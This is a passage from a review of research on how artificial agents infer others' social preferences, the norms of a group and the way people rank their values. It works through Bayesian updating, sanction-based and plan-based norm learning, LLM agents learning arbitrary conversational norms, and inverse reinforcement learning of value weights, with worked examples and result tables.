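U = (weight on own points × own points) + (weight on the other's points × the other's points)

It then assumes noisy rationality, meaning that the agent chooses each option with probability proportional to e^(U/τ). The "temperature" τ is the inverse of β, so a higher τ makes the agent's choices more erratic. The observer starts with a prior over all combinations of weights. After each choice, it multiplies the probability of each combination by the probability of that choice under that combination, then rescales the results to add up to one.

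Suppose a chooser can take 4 points and leave the other player 1, or take 2 and leave the other 5. If τ is 1 and the chooser's weight on its own points is 1, it picks the generous option with probability 0.88 when its weight on the other's points is 1, 0.5 when that weight is 0.5, and 0.12 when it is zero. Seeing the generous choice therefore shifts the observer's belief gradually towards higher weights. If both options give each player 3 points, the choice doesn't change the observer's belief.

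The design of the games determines what an observer can learn. In the usual dictator game, the chooser divides a fixed sum. A chooser that starts with more and gives some away both helps the other player and narrows the gap between them, so an observer can't tell from the gift which of these it cares about. Varying the payoffs separates the two motives. If a chooser has 3 points either way and gives the other player 3 instead of 1, it may care about the other player or dislike being ahead. If it gives the other player 5 instead of 3, it can't be doing so because it dislikes being ahead.

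In simulations, the model's estimates of how much a chooser cared about others correlated with the true values at 0.89 after 24 rounds. The estimates were more accurate for consistent choosers than for erratic ones.

In the first experiment with people, each of 83 participants repeatedly watched four computer programs make choices and predicted each program's next choice. The researchers used programs so that they would know the true motives behind the choices. The table shows how the programs responded to different offers.

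| Offer, compared with the alternative | Utilitarian | Selfish | Competitive | Masochistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooser gains 4, other gains 2 | Takes it | Takes it | Takes it | Refuses |
| Chooser gains 4, other loses 2 | Takes it | Takes it | Takes it | Refuses |
| Chooser gains 2, other gains 4 | Takes it | Takes it | Refuses | Refuses |
| Chooser gains 2, other loses 4 | Refuses | Takes it | Takes it | Refuses |

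The first two offers show an observer only whether the chooser is the masochist. The observer needs the third offer to tell a selfish chooser from a competitive one, and the fourth to tell a selfish chooser from a utilitarian one.

The researchers then tested which model best matched the participants' predictions. They gave each model an error score, which rises when the model assigns a low probability to a participant's prediction.

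| Model of how participants predict | Error score |
|---|---|
| Utility Bayesian Model | 5,811 |
| Best of over 15,000 models with a few discrete types | About 8,470 |
| Prior beliefs only, with no learning | 10,684 |
| Latest choice only, with no memory | 12,058 |
| Random guessing | 13,272 |
| The programs' four true types, in their true proportions | 17,381 |

The researchers built the discrete models from a grid of 25 combinations of the two weights. They tried every set of three or four combinations, plus a sample of the sets of five and six. They conclude that people track motives as graded positions and don't sort one another into categories.

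This may overstate the case for a continuum. The main version of the Utility Bayesian Model used a grid of 441 combinations, but a version with only the 25 did about as well. The researchers accept that they were really comparing levels of detail. Their results are strong evidence against a list of three to six types, at least for these games, but much weaker evidence against a list of 25.

The scores also measure how well a model describes people's reasoning, which may not be the best way to reason. The model that knew the true types came last because the participants didn't know them, but an artificial modeller that did know them should use them.

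A continuous scale doesn't solve the problem of the missing rule either. It covers every weight B might put on B's own points and on the other player's, but "first come, first served" isn't a weight on either. The researchers point out that if a model leaves out a motive, that motive's effect ends up in the estimates of the remaining motives. For example, if a model has no term for concern for others, that concern will show up in its estimates as a dislike of inequality.

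### Starting from the wrong expectations

In a second experiment, 73 students played against one another with random payoffs, sometimes choosing and sometimes predicting. Stanley and colleagues compared 526 utility functions and used the one that fitted best, which has separate weights for disliking being behind and disliking being ahead. They could then compare what people initially expected of others with how people actually chose.

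| Average weight | Predictors' initial expectation | Choosers' estimated preference |
|---|---|---|
| Own points | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Other player's points | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Dislike of being behind | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Dislike of being ahead | −0.04 | 0.26 |

Predictors expected others to mind being behind and, if anything, to slightly enjoy being ahead. The choosers showed the reverse, and 68% of them disliked being ahead more than being behind. The predictors' expectations didn't correlate significantly with their own preferences, so they weren't simply assuming that others were like themselves.

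The predictors were wrong about this group of students, but perhaps not about people in general. Most earlier studies found, as the predictors expected, that people mind being behind more than being ahead. The researchers suspect that the narrower games and simpler utility functions in those studies distorted the results. But the choosers in their own study knew they might meet the same players again, which could have made them more generous.

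Informative evidence can correct a bad starting point. If A had begun by giving "need" a probability of only 0.1, two acts of serving a sick stranger before a healthy partner would have raised it to 0.69, and a third to 0.91. A would have needed about one more act than if it had started at even odds.

A wrong first belief about another agent can have effects that last after the belief is corrected. Albrecht and colleagues gave their program different priors in 78 simple games. The priors often affected its long-term payoffs, even though it usually identified its opponent quickly. Its first moves depended on its prior, and the opponent responded to those moves. Similarly, if A expects B to cheat strangers and is rude to B from the first visit, A may still get worse service after soon learning that B is fair.

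### Which doubts shrink with more data

More observations reduce A's doubt about which of the listed rules B follows, as long as the rules predict different behaviour in the cases A sees. A still can't distinguish between values that would produce the same behaviour everywhere, and older observations may mislead A if B's preferences have changed since.

A will also remain somewhat unsure what B will do next, however well A knows B's rule. Before seeing B act, A expects B to serve a sick stranger before a healthy partner with probability 0.55. After B has done so twice, the probability rises to 0.87. It can never exceed 0.9, because A assumes that even a need-follower makes an exception one time in ten.

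That assumption may be wrong. If a need-follower would serve the stranger only 60% of the time, B's first act should have raised the probability of "need" to 0.75 instead of 0.82. A could treat B's reliability as another unknown and learn it along with B's rule, but this would take more data. The Utility Bayesian Model instead fits a temperature to each participant and keeps it fixed while the participant's beliefs about motives change.

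Albrecht and colleagues prove that a modeller's predictions will eventually become as accurate as if it knew the other agent's type, provided that the type is on the modeller's list of possible types, has a prior above zero and never changes. But the modeller may never find out which type it is. In one of their examples, the other agent cooperates for as long as the modeller does. Each time the modeller betrays it, it turns hostile for good with a probability of 0.1 if it is one type and 0.5 if it is the other. A modeller that always cooperates will predict perfectly but learn nothing about how forgiving the other agent is. If the modeller starts from even odds, betrays the other agent once and sees it turn hostile immediately, it can be 83% sure that it has met the less forgiving type. It will never become surer, because both types behave identically once hostile.

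## How does an agent learn the norms that others follow?

Suppose A opens a medicine store in a town it has never visited. The local storekeepers have unwritten rules about whom to serve first, and A will lose customers and partners if it breaks them. A needs to work out what norms already hold in this society, a task researchers call norm identification. Because the norms belong to a whole group, A can use evidence from many agents.

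An agent that joins a group can learn its norms by asking the locals or by watching them. *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) gives several reasons why asking may not work: the norms may be implicit, the newcomer and the locals may not share a vocabulary, some of the locals may be malicious, and the norms may change later. The newcomer therefore also has to learn by watching what gets punished, what everyone avoids, or both.

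### Learning from punishments

An obvious sign of a norm is that somebody gets into trouble for breaking it. Cranefield and colleagues describe a family of methods that Savarimuthu and colleagues based on this idea. The newcomer records what agents do, notes when one sanctions another, and works out which situations lead to sanctions. It has to recognise a sanction before it knows any of the norms, but this is often possible. For example, we can tell that someone who shouts and gestures angrily is displeased without hearing the words.

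Prohibitions are easier to learn this way than obligations. If people shout at anyone who drops litter, the cause comes just before the shouting. But if a waiter shouts at a customer who ordered, ate, paid and left, the cause is something the customer didn't do. The newcomer has to find customers who did the same things without being shouted at and see what else they did, such as leaving a tip.

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that learn norms from sanctions and also create those norms. In one of the paper's two simulated worlds, agents plant and eat berries of three colours. Each colour of berry grows faster the more of it there is, so the group does best by planting only one colour. Agents can also "zap" others nearby, which freezes them for a while.

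1. Whenever one agent is close enough to zap another, a public record stores what it saw and whether it zapped.
2. Each agent uses this record to train a classifier, a neural network that predicts from a scene whether the group would disapprove.
3. Each agent gets a small extra reward for zapping when its classifier predicts disapproval, and a penalty for zapping when it doesn't.

The classifiers soon predicted the zaps well. Groups of agents with classifiers were more likely to settle on one colour than groups without them, and they collected more reward.

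The method assumes that everyone knows which events are sanctions. It also counts every missed chance to zap as approval, whereas in Costa's theory an agent may stay silent about conduct it has a right to blame. And agents sometimes zap for reasons unrelated to norms, such as competing for a berry. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the classifiers may first have learned a pattern as simple as zapping a likely competitor.

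Once agents follow a norm and stop doing what others punish, the classifier gets no new examples of punished behavior and may forget what it learned. The researchers therefore stopped training the classifiers after 50 million steps. When they let the training continue in their second world, where agents clean up pollution, the group's earnings rose early and then fell. They aren't sure forgetting caused the fall, because the classifiers may instead have learned from stray zaps to punish cooperative agents.

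A newcomer like A may also arrive after everyone has learned to obey, when there are hardly any sanctions to see, and it sees only what happens nearby. When Vinitsky and colleagues let agents learn only from sanctions they had seen themselves, the groups did better than those without classifiers but worse than those with the public record.

### Learning from what agents avoid

*Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020; method first presented at a workshop in 2013) covers the opposite case, in which everyone complies. If agents never take a convenient shortcut, there may be a rule against it. The newcomer looks for such rules in four steps.

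1. It watches an agent complete a task and works out the agent's goal and plan.
2. It lists the other plans that would have achieved the same goal from the same starting point.
3. It records everything the agent did as a possible obligation, and everything that appears only in the other plans as a possible prohibition.
4. As it watches more agents, it drops any obligation that someone has skipped and any prohibition that someone has ignored.

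In Oren and Meneguzzi's example, travellers may not pass through London. Suppose everyone who flies from Aberdeen to Paris changes planes in Amsterdam, although London would work equally well. A newcomer observing them will list London as possibly forbidden and Amsterdam as possibly obligatory. If one traveller then breaks the rule and goes through London, the newcomer permanently drops the prohibition. Oren and Meneguzzi address this with a second version of their method, which counts the evidence for and against each norm and keeps only norms with a high enough ratio of the two.

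Both versions assume that the newcomer knows every plan the others could have chosen and correctly identifies the one they used. Even then, agents may avoid something for reasons other than a norm. The flight through London may cost more, or it may not run on the days the newcomer is watching. Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge that a newcomer using the method can mistake a lack of alternatives, or a preference for a better option, for an obligation. In A's new town, storekeepers who never sell on credit may be obeying a rule, or they may only want to make sure they get paid.

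### Combining the evidence

Cranefield and colleagues use both kinds of evidence. Their agents travel between the points of a network, and the norms require or forbid visiting certain points. For each candidate norm, the newcomer tracks the odds that the norm holds against there being no norms, and updates them by Bayes' rule after every journey.

To do this, it needs a model of how the travellers behave. In this model, an agent first decides whether to comply. If it complies, it picks at random among the plans that don't break the norm, and otherwise it picks among all its plans. In most of the experiments, agents complied 99% of the time. Others noticed 99% of violations and punished 99% of those they noticed. Every step also carried a 1% chance of a punishment unrelated to norms.

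Suppose four equally good routes lead to the market, one of them passes a temple, and the candidate norm is "never pass the temple". Each observation then multiplies the odds in favour of the norm by the amounts below. The last column gives the amounts if the newcomer assumes that agents comply only 70% of the time.

| What the newcomer sees | Effect of the route | Effect of the punishment, or its absence | Combined effect | Combined effect at 70% compliance |
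|---|---|---|---|---|
| A traveller avoids the temple, and nobody punishes it | × 1.33 | × 1 | × 1.33 | × 1.23 |
| A traveller passes the temple, and somebody punishes it | × 0.01 | × 98 | × 0.98 | × 29 |
| A traveller passes the temple, and nobody punishes it | × 0.01 | × 0.02 | × 0.0002 | × 0.006 |

The newcomer learns slowly from seeing others comply, since even ten journeys that avoid the temple raise the odds of the norm only about 17-fold. A punished violation is strong evidence for the norm if the newcomer expects violations to be common. If it assumes that almost everyone complies, it learns almost nothing from the punishment, because the violation counts against the norm about as strongly as the punishment counts for it. The newcomer therefore needs a reasonable estimate of how often the locals comply with their norms before it knows what those norms are.

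Cranefield and colleagues compared their method with the two earlier ones on a network of 35 points, scoring the learner's behaviour, not its list of norms. In each cell of the table, the first figure is precision, the share of the learner's plans that complied with the real norms, and the second is recall, the share of permitted plans that the learner was willing to use. All figures are averages after 20 observations.

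| How often agents broke the norms | Bayesian method | Sanction-based method | Plan-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65% / 96% | 45% / 5% | 0% / 0% |
| 30% | 67% / 85% | 5% / 1% | 0% / 0% |
| 60% | 62% / 81% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| 100% | 57% / 74% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The older methods inferred so many norms that they ruled out almost everything the real norms allowed. Cranefield and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may be somewhat unfair to these methods, because the real norms were of the kinds that the Bayesian method can express. Even so, about a third or more of the Bayesian learner's plans broke a real norm.

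The researchers scored conduct partly because different norms can have the same effect. If only two roads lead from a crossroads to the market, a ban on the left road has the same effect as a duty to take the right one. The newcomer doesn't need to know which of these norms the locals have unless somebody builds a third road.

The Bayesian method also needs a starting probability for every norm, even one for which A has no evidence yet. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) mentions a proposal by Sarathy and colleagues to record the context in which a norm applies and a measure of uncertainty based on Dempster–Shafer theory. This theory allows some belief to be left uncommitted, so A could distinguish having no evidence from having evidence that points equally in both directions.

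### Assuming that everyone shares the norms

A newcomer usually has to consider many possible norms, several of which may hold at once. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, studied this problem in a Markov game, where agents act step by step, their joint actions change the state of the world, and each collects its own rewards. The agents gathered apples beside a river. Pollution gradually built up in the river and slowed the growth of new apples. Some agents were cleaners, some were farmers, and some had neither job.

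The learner considered 68 possible norms, such as "if you're a cleaner, clean the river when it is more than 30% dirty". Any combination of them might be in force, which gives 2⁶⁸ possibilities, or about 3 × 10²⁰. If each of three agents could have a different combination, there would be more than 10⁶¹ possibilities. The agents might also be unsure what the norms are and act on guesses.

Oldenburg and Tan make the problem manageable with two shortcuts. The learner assumes that all other agents follow the same norms and know them with certainty, so it doesn't have to work out what each agent believes. It also updates its belief in each norm separately, as if that norm were the only one, so it tracks only 68 probabilities.

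For each candidate norm, the learner calculates how good each action would be for an agent that wants apples but also obeys the norm. It then predicts how the agents would behave if they were noisily rational, and compares this with what they did. If an agent walks past ripe apples on someone else's land, a norm against taking them explains this better than the agent's desire for apples does. The learner can infer norms this way without seeing any sanctions.

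In the main test, three experienced agents followed five norms while the learner watched and took part for 300 steps. Earlier trial-and-error methods needed millions of steps. The learner accepted a norm once it judged the norm at least 95% likely to be real. By the end, it had accepted 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it had accepted were real. When the others followed just one norm, these figures fell to 57% and 6%.

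Farmers had to pay the cleaners in apples, which meant running after them, and the farmers often failed. The learner often took these failures as a sign that there was no such obligation, so its confidence in the obligation averaged only 0.4 at the end. It also came to believe that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty. The cleaners never let the river get that dirty, so nobody had a chance to break this rule. Oldenburg and Tan call such cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". The second shortcut, considering each rule alone, also caused errors. If a rule applies when the river is more than 30% dirty, a similar rule for 40% explains much of the same behaviour, so the learner may accept both.

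The first shortcut has a more serious drawback for a moral modeller, because it leaves out who holds which norm. The norms can refer to roles, so farmers and cleaners can have different duties, but two cleaners can't disagree about what cleaners should do. Suppose A sees each of ten storekeepers choose once between serving a sick stranger and serving a healthy partner. Five serve the stranger and five serve the partner. If A assumes that they all share one rule, and uses the same starting odds and probabilities as it did for B, it will be 95% sure that they all put partners first. If A keeps a separate record for each storekeeper, it will be 82% sure that each of the first five puts need first and 89% sure that each of the others puts partners first. The separate records describe the town much better, but each is based on a single act.

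The assumption can also become true because agents act on it. Oldenburg and Tan put three learners together with no experienced agents to learn from. Each looked for the norms the others were following and tried out norms it thought might hold, which gave the others something to observe. They gradually agreed on a set of norms, many of which served no purpose. This is useful if the aim is coordination. But if A wants to know what the storekeepers believed before it arrived, it has to allow for the possibility that they are also learning from A.

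### A newcomer that copies too much

Newer agents built on language models don't need a list of candidate norms, since they can describe a rule in their own words. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested whether such agents can learn a group's norms from interaction alone. They used 48 arbitrary norms so that the models couldn't rely on what they had learned in training. For example, agents might have to include a light-bulb emoji, write exactly three paragraphs, begin with the made-up word "gramblix", or replace every "and" with "drendal".

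The newcomer was Gemma-3 4B, a small language model. It joined two "background agents", both GPT-5-nano, which always followed the norm. The group worked through 50 difficult multiple-choice questions, with three rounds of discussion for each. If the newcomer's last message complied with the norm, the background agents shared their answers and reasoning. Otherwise they replied only "No response." At first the newcomer mostly watched the others, and later it mostly took part. It had an incentive to learn the norm, because seeing the others' reasoning improved its answers considerably.

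In the simplest version, the newcomer got a record of its last ten discussions and no other help. It rarely followed the norm, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%. This version largely failed even with Claude Sonnet, a far more capable model.

They then added a "normative module", a separate component that edits the newcomer's message before the others see it. They tried four designs.

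| Design | What it does | Evidence it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Rewrites the message to match the way the background agents write, without stating a rule | Discussions among the background agents |
| Infer + Edit | Describes the norm in a sentence or two, then edits the message to fit | Discussions among the background agents |
| Contrastive | Looks for what separates the two kinds of message, states a rule and revises it later | The background agents' messages and the newcomer's rejected ones |
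| Theory of Mind | Estimates what each background agent thinks the norm is and how strongly it enforces it, then combines these estimates into a rule | The background agents' messages and the newcomer's own |

The modules, which ran on Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3 8B or GPT-5 Nano, helped a great deal, but the results depended heavily on the model. Averaged over the designs, newcomers followed the norm 69% of the time with Gemma 4 31B, 36% with Qwen3 8B and 35% with GPT-5 Nano. With the Infer + Edit design, the rate was 63% on Gemma 4 31B but only 6% on Qwen3 8B. Direct Edit was the most successful design overall, at 61%, although it never produces a statement of the norm. A newcomer can therefore comply fairly well without having any rule that it could add to a moral model.

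The kind of norm also mattered. Norms that required adding a symbol or phrase were the easiest, at 61%, while those that required an exact count reached only 17%. Some differences are hard to explain if the models were learning rules. With Qwen3 8B, Direct Edit followed a norm to begin messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time, but followed the same norm with the equally meaningless "zorbax" only 2% of the time.

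The Theory of Mind design comes closest to what A is trying to do. Wynn and colleagues tested whether the design would improve if it also estimated what the background agents thought of the newcomer, such as whether they thought the newcomer knew the norm. On six norms with Qwen3 8B, this raised compliance from 20.0% to 21.1%, a difference far too small to mean much given how widely the results varied between norms.

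The researchers next gave individual background agents their own habits. One agent might write everything in lowercase, for example, though nobody required this or shut out agents that didn't do it. The newcomers copied these habits along with the norm, and those that followed the norm best also tended to copy the most. Many copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. In one case the Theory of Mind module correctly identified the norm, which was to include a lightning-bolt emoji, but its description also required a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish".

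Finally, Wynn and colleagues made it harder for the newcomer to copy everything the background agents did. They gave those agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet, limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words, and told both the newcomer and its module about the limit. The newcomer should have dropped the sonnets and kept the norm, but both accuracy and compliance fell steeply for nearly all combinations of design and model. With Gemma 4 31B, the best of the module models, both fell by more than half.

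Wynn and colleagues contrast this with studies of children, who also copy pointless actions, apparently because they take them for norms, but copy less when they lose something by doing so. They conclude that the models imitate behaviour without inferring which parts the group enforces.

The evidence for this is stronger for some designs than for others. The Direct Edit prompt instructs the model to make the message "consistent with the communication patterns observed" and doesn't mention norms or sanctions, so a model that copies every habit is following its instructions. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind prompts instruct the model to find the simplest rule that separates the background agents' messages from the newcomer's. These two designs copied somewhat less but still failed to isolate the norm. The Contrastive design was also handicapped by its editing prompt, which allowed only plain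 text without special characters, although many of the norms required a symbol or an emoji.

The experiment also covers only one newcomer model and three module models, so larger models might do better inside a module. The norms were arbitrary by design. A newcomer learning moral norms could use what it already knows about people, for example that they are more likely to have a rule about helping the sick than one about saying "gramblix". This would help it ignore irrelevant habits, but could mislead it in a town with unusual morals.

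### Complying with a norm and adopting it

A could know all of the town's norms and still not know which storekeepers believe in them. Oren and Meneguzzi note that agents may comply because it is rational, because they fear punishment, or out of benevolence. A second newcomer to the debates would have seen the first one follow the norm faithfully by beginning every message with "gramblix", even though the first one only wanted help with the questions. Costa's moral model has a row for the norms that B has adopted, and none of these methods is designed to fill it.

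People seem to distinguish what someone wants from what a norm requires. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, asked 200 people in the United States about two short stories. In one, Bailey finishes a meal and can return the tray or leave it on the table. Participants thought Bailey was more likely to want to return the tray if there was a norm of returning it. They also thought the norm made Bailey more likely to return it whether or not Bailey wanted to. So if Bailey returns the tray, an observer has reason to think both that the norm exists and that Bailey wants to return it, but can't tell how much each contributed.

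When Bailey left the tray, participants became less confident that there was a norm. Their confidence rose again if a bystander, Casey, asked Bailey to return it. They also took the request as a sign that Casey wanted the tray returned. A second story, about littering, produced the same pattern.

Tan and Ong also compared several models of how people reason about norms. In the littering story, the best model had norms affecting both what people want and what they do. In the tray story, a model in which norms only change what people want fitted the participants' conclusions slightly better, although their other answers counted against it. People may not all reason about norms in the same way.

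Casey's request suggests what A could look for. Suppose the town fines storekeepers who don't serve the sickest first. B would probably obey whether it believed in the norm or only feared the fine, so its obedience is poor evidence that it has adopted the norm. If B also criticises a storekeeper who has escaped the fine, that is better evidence, because B had nothing to fear from staying silent, but it still isn't proof. In the berry game, Vinitsky and colleagues found that some groups settled on blue berries, which none of the agents preferred. An agent in such a group could punish others for planting red berries only because its program rewarded it for punishing whatever the group punished.

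## How does an agent learn how another ranks its values?

Two storekeepers may both care about need and loyalty, and agree on all the town's norms, yet serve different customers because one gives more weight to need and the other to loyalty. To predict what B will do when these values conflict, A has to learn B's value system. Costa's moral model has no row for value systems, so A needs a way to represent B's as well as a way to learn it.

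### Dividing up the task

Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, divide the work into three steps, which together they call value inference.

1. **Identification:** find out which values matter in a particular setting.
2. **Estimation:** work out how important each of these values is to each agent.
3. **Aggregation:** combine the individual value systems into one for the whole group.

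A mistake in one step carries over into the next. If A leaves loyalty off the list, A can't discover in the second step that B values loyalty. Liscio and colleagues consider general lists of basic human values too broad for practical use. They also note that people rank values differently in different settings. Someone who usually puts freedom above safety may do the opposite in a pandemic.

A needs only identification and estimation to understand B. Aggregation matters if A wants one set of priorities for the whole town, and the result depends on an ethical choice about how to combine the residents' weights. Suppose four storekeepers give need a weight of 0.8 and a fifth gives it 0.2. A could minimize the total distance from all five weights, which gives 0.8, or minimize the largest distance from any one of them, which gives 0.5, a weight that no storekeeper holds. The second method is also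 easier to manipulate. If the fifth storekeeper falsely reports a weight of zero, the second method's result drops to 0.4, while the first method still gives 0.8.

These three steps don't cover what each value means in practice, which affects everything A concludes about B's priorities. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) treat learning these meanings as a separate problem in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*.

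### Meaning and weight

"Loyalty" is only a label until someone specifies which acts are more loyal than others. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this specification a grounding. For m values, it gives each option e a list of scores,

G(e) = (A₁(e), A₂(e), ..., Aₘ(e))

where Aᵢ(e) measures how far the option serves value i. The agent's value system then combines the scores into a single number:

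worth of e = w₁A₁(e) + w₂A₂(e) + ... + wₘAₘ(e)

The weights w₁ to wₘ show how important each value is to the agent. They are never negative and can always be rescaled to add up to one. The agent prefers whichever option is worth more.

With only need and loyalty to consider, A has to learn a single number, the weight w that B puts on need. Loyalty gets the rest:

worth = w × need + (1 − w) × loyalty

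Suppose B serves a very sick stranger, an option that scores 0.9 for need and 0.2 for loyalty, and turns away a mildly ill partner, who would have scored 0.4 and 0.8. If B chose the option worth more to it, then

0.9w + 0.2(1 − w) ≥ 0.4w + 0.8(1 − w)

which means that w is at least 0.545. The next day B serves a partner who scores 0.5 and 0.8 instead of a sicker stranger who scores 0.7 and 0.1. This time

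0.5w + 0.8(1 − w) ≥ 0.7w + 0.1(1 − w)

so w is at most 0.778. After two choices, A knows that B cares more about need than about loyalty, but not overwhelmingly so.

All of this assumes that A has scored the options as B would. Suppose the partner whom B turned away on the first day had bought medicine there only twice. A counts any repeat customer as a partner and scores the option 0.8 for loyalty, but B would score it 0.5. With B's score, the lower limit on the weight B gives to need falls from 0.545 to 0.375, so B may well care more about loyalty than about need. A has misjudged how much B cares about loyalty because they define it differently, and A can't detect this mistake from B's choice.

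The weights also depend on the scale of the scores, so calling one value "twice as important" as another means little without saying how the scores measure each value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give the example of a driver who considers efficiency twice as important as sustainability. A route through the city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. The driver takes the highway, because 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4 is better than 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6. But if someone measured travel time in units half as long, the efficiency scores would double to −3.6 and −4.2, and a driver with the same weights would take the city route.

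### Learning one agent's weights

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn the grounding and the weights separately, from different kinds of evidence. For the grounding, people who know the field compare pairs of behaviours and say how much better one serves a given value than the other. A neural network then learns scores that reproduce these comparisons. Watching good behaviour wouldn't be enough, because if someone always picks the most loyal of three options, an observer can't tell which of the other two is more loyal.

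To learn the weights, the program observes the agent's actions and uses a form of inverse reinforcement learning. It starts with guessed weights, works out how an agent with those weights would behave, and compares how often that agent and the real one take each action in each situation. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference and repeats.

They tested the method on two simulations. In one, firefighters weigh professionalism, which means following good practice, against "proximity", which means saving lives at all costs. Evacuating people from a fierce fire serves proximity but may be unprofessional if the firefighter knows little about the building. The program learned the weights six firefighters gave these values to within 0.002. More than 99% of the time, it correctly predicted which of two random sequences of actions a firefighter would prefer.

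The other simulation used part of Shanghai's road network, where drivers cared about sustainability (using less fuel), comfort and efficiency (saving time). The table shows four of the ten drivers, with their weights in that order.

| True weights | Learned weights | Preferences predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 / 1 / 0 | 0.009 / 0.982 / 0.009 | 99.8% |
| 0 / 0.67 / 0.33 | 0.127 / 0.695 / 0.178 | 98.3% |
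| 0.67 / 0.33 / 0 | 0.541 / 0.318 / 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0 / 0.33 / 0.67 | 0.148 / 0.405 / 0.447 | 95.0% |

The last driver gives sustainability no weight, but the program estimated a weight of almost 0.15. Faster roads in this network also tend to save fuel, so a driver in a hurry looks a little like one who cares about the environment. The learned weights reproduced every driver's choice of routes perfectly, so more observation on the same roads wouldn't have corrected them.

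These results come from ideal conditions. The researchers gave the program the agents' complete rules for choosing actions, so it didn't have to estimate their habits from a limited number of trips. The comparisons for the grounding came from the true scores and included exactly how much better one behaviour was than another, whereas people could give only rough ratings. The simulated agents also chose by their weighted values, as the method assumes. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say it is still unclear how well the results will carry over to real data.

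### Sorting a society into groups

Learning every storekeeper's weights separately takes a lot of data. A single average for the town takes less, but may not match anyone's weights. The 2026 paper on societies proposes a compromise, which is to find a small number of groups whose members have similar priorities.

1. Each agent compares pairs of behaviours, once for each value ("which of these is safer?") and once overall ("which do you prefer?").
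2. The program assigns each agent to the group whose weights best fit its overall preferences.
3. It adjusts each group's weights, and the grounding that all the groups share, to fit the answers better.
4. It repeats the second and third steps, and from time to time asks agents about new behaviours, chosen from those that its current estimates would produce.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use three measures to judge the result, each running from 0 to 1.

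- **Coherence** is the average share of an agent's comparisons about a value that the shared grounding gets right.
- **Representativeness** is the average share of an agent's overall preferences that its group's weights get right.
- **Conciseness** is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar groups disagree.

Suppose A sorts ten storekeepers into two groups. If each group's weights correctly predict nine out of ten of its members' preferences, representativeness is 0.9. If the two sets of weights give different answers in three out of ten comparisons, conciseness is 0.3. A could make representativeness as high as possible by putting every storekeeper in a separate group, but some of these groups would probably be nearly identical, so conciseness would be low. To balance the two, the program looks for the grouping with the lowest value of

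(1 − representativeness) ÷ (1 + conciseness)

but only after finding the most coherent grounding it can.

The researchers tested this on a smaller version of the firefighter simulation and on a driving simulation in which cars try to reach a destination, avoid endangering pedestrians and stay off bumpy roads. The results are averages over ten runs, measured on comparisons held back from the initial training.

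| | Firefighters | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated agents | 15 | 28 |
| Different value systems among them | 5 | 14 |
| Groups found | 4 or 5 | 4 to 6 |
| Representativeness | 0.968 | 0.908 |
| Coherence | 0.967 (professionalism), 0.951 (proximity) | 0.886 (achievement), 0.883 (safety), 0.748 (comfort) |
| Conciseness | 0.049 | 0.044 |

About five groups were enough to predict 91% of the preferences of cars with 14 different value systems. An existing method, adapted for comparison, reached 89% with five to nine groups. The researchers' earlier method, which learns from a fixed set of comparisons with no further questions, reached 77%. But the groups had low conciseness, meaning that the two most similar ones disagreed on only about one comparison in twenty. In some runs, two groups with different weights led to the same behaviour. The shared grounding also got about a quarter of the comparisons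 about comfort wrong.

Agents can share one grounding only if they nearly agree on what each value means. The researchers think this is realistic in many fields, such as medicine. They also argue that agents' priorities can't be meaningfully compared without a shared grounding, since a weight of 0.6 on loyalty means little if every agent defines loyalty differently. But their simulated agents all had the same grounding by design, so the tests don't show what happens when agents disagree about what a value means. The paper on individual agents gives fairness as an example of such disagreement, since it can mean balanced give and take or an equal division of work, and notes that a multicultural society may have no common grounding. If half the storekeepers in A's town counted every repeat customer as a partner and half didn't, no shared grounding could fit them all. Coherence would drop, which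 would at least warn A if A had asked about loyalty separately.

A study of real choices shows that coherence doesn't catch every problem with meaning. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, applied the earlier method to 388 train travellers in Switzerland, who had each chosen between two routes nine times. The researchers assumed that the travellers cared about time, cost and comfort. They counted a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and more frequent trains, without asking the travellers what comfort meant to them. In the 28% of cases where one route had fewer changes and the other had more frequent trains, they let the program decide which was more comfortable.

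When the program had to describe all the travellers with one set of weights, it gave comfort a weight of 0.99 and ignored time and cost. It still predicted 80.7% of the choices, with a perfect coherence of 1. The researchers suspect that comfort's weight was so high because the program could set the meaning of comfort itself in 28% of cases. If so, some of the "comfortable" routes may simply have been ones that travellers chose for other reasons, and the travellers may have cared about comfort much less than the weight suggests.

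With three groups, representativeness rose to 84.5%, and the two most similar groups disagreed on about 43% of the comparisons.

| Group | Average size | Main weights | Preferences predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | Comfort 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Time | 88 | Time 0.70, comfort 0.26 | 79.7% |
| Cost | 38 | Cost 0.89 | 81.6% |

The program had no information about why anyone was travelling, but 23% of the time group were on business, compared with 9% of all travellers. Shoppers made up 16% of the cost group, compared with 8% of all travellers. This is some evidence that the groups reflect real differences between people. Travellers in the same group may still differ a lot, so A would learn less about B from B's group than from B's own choices.

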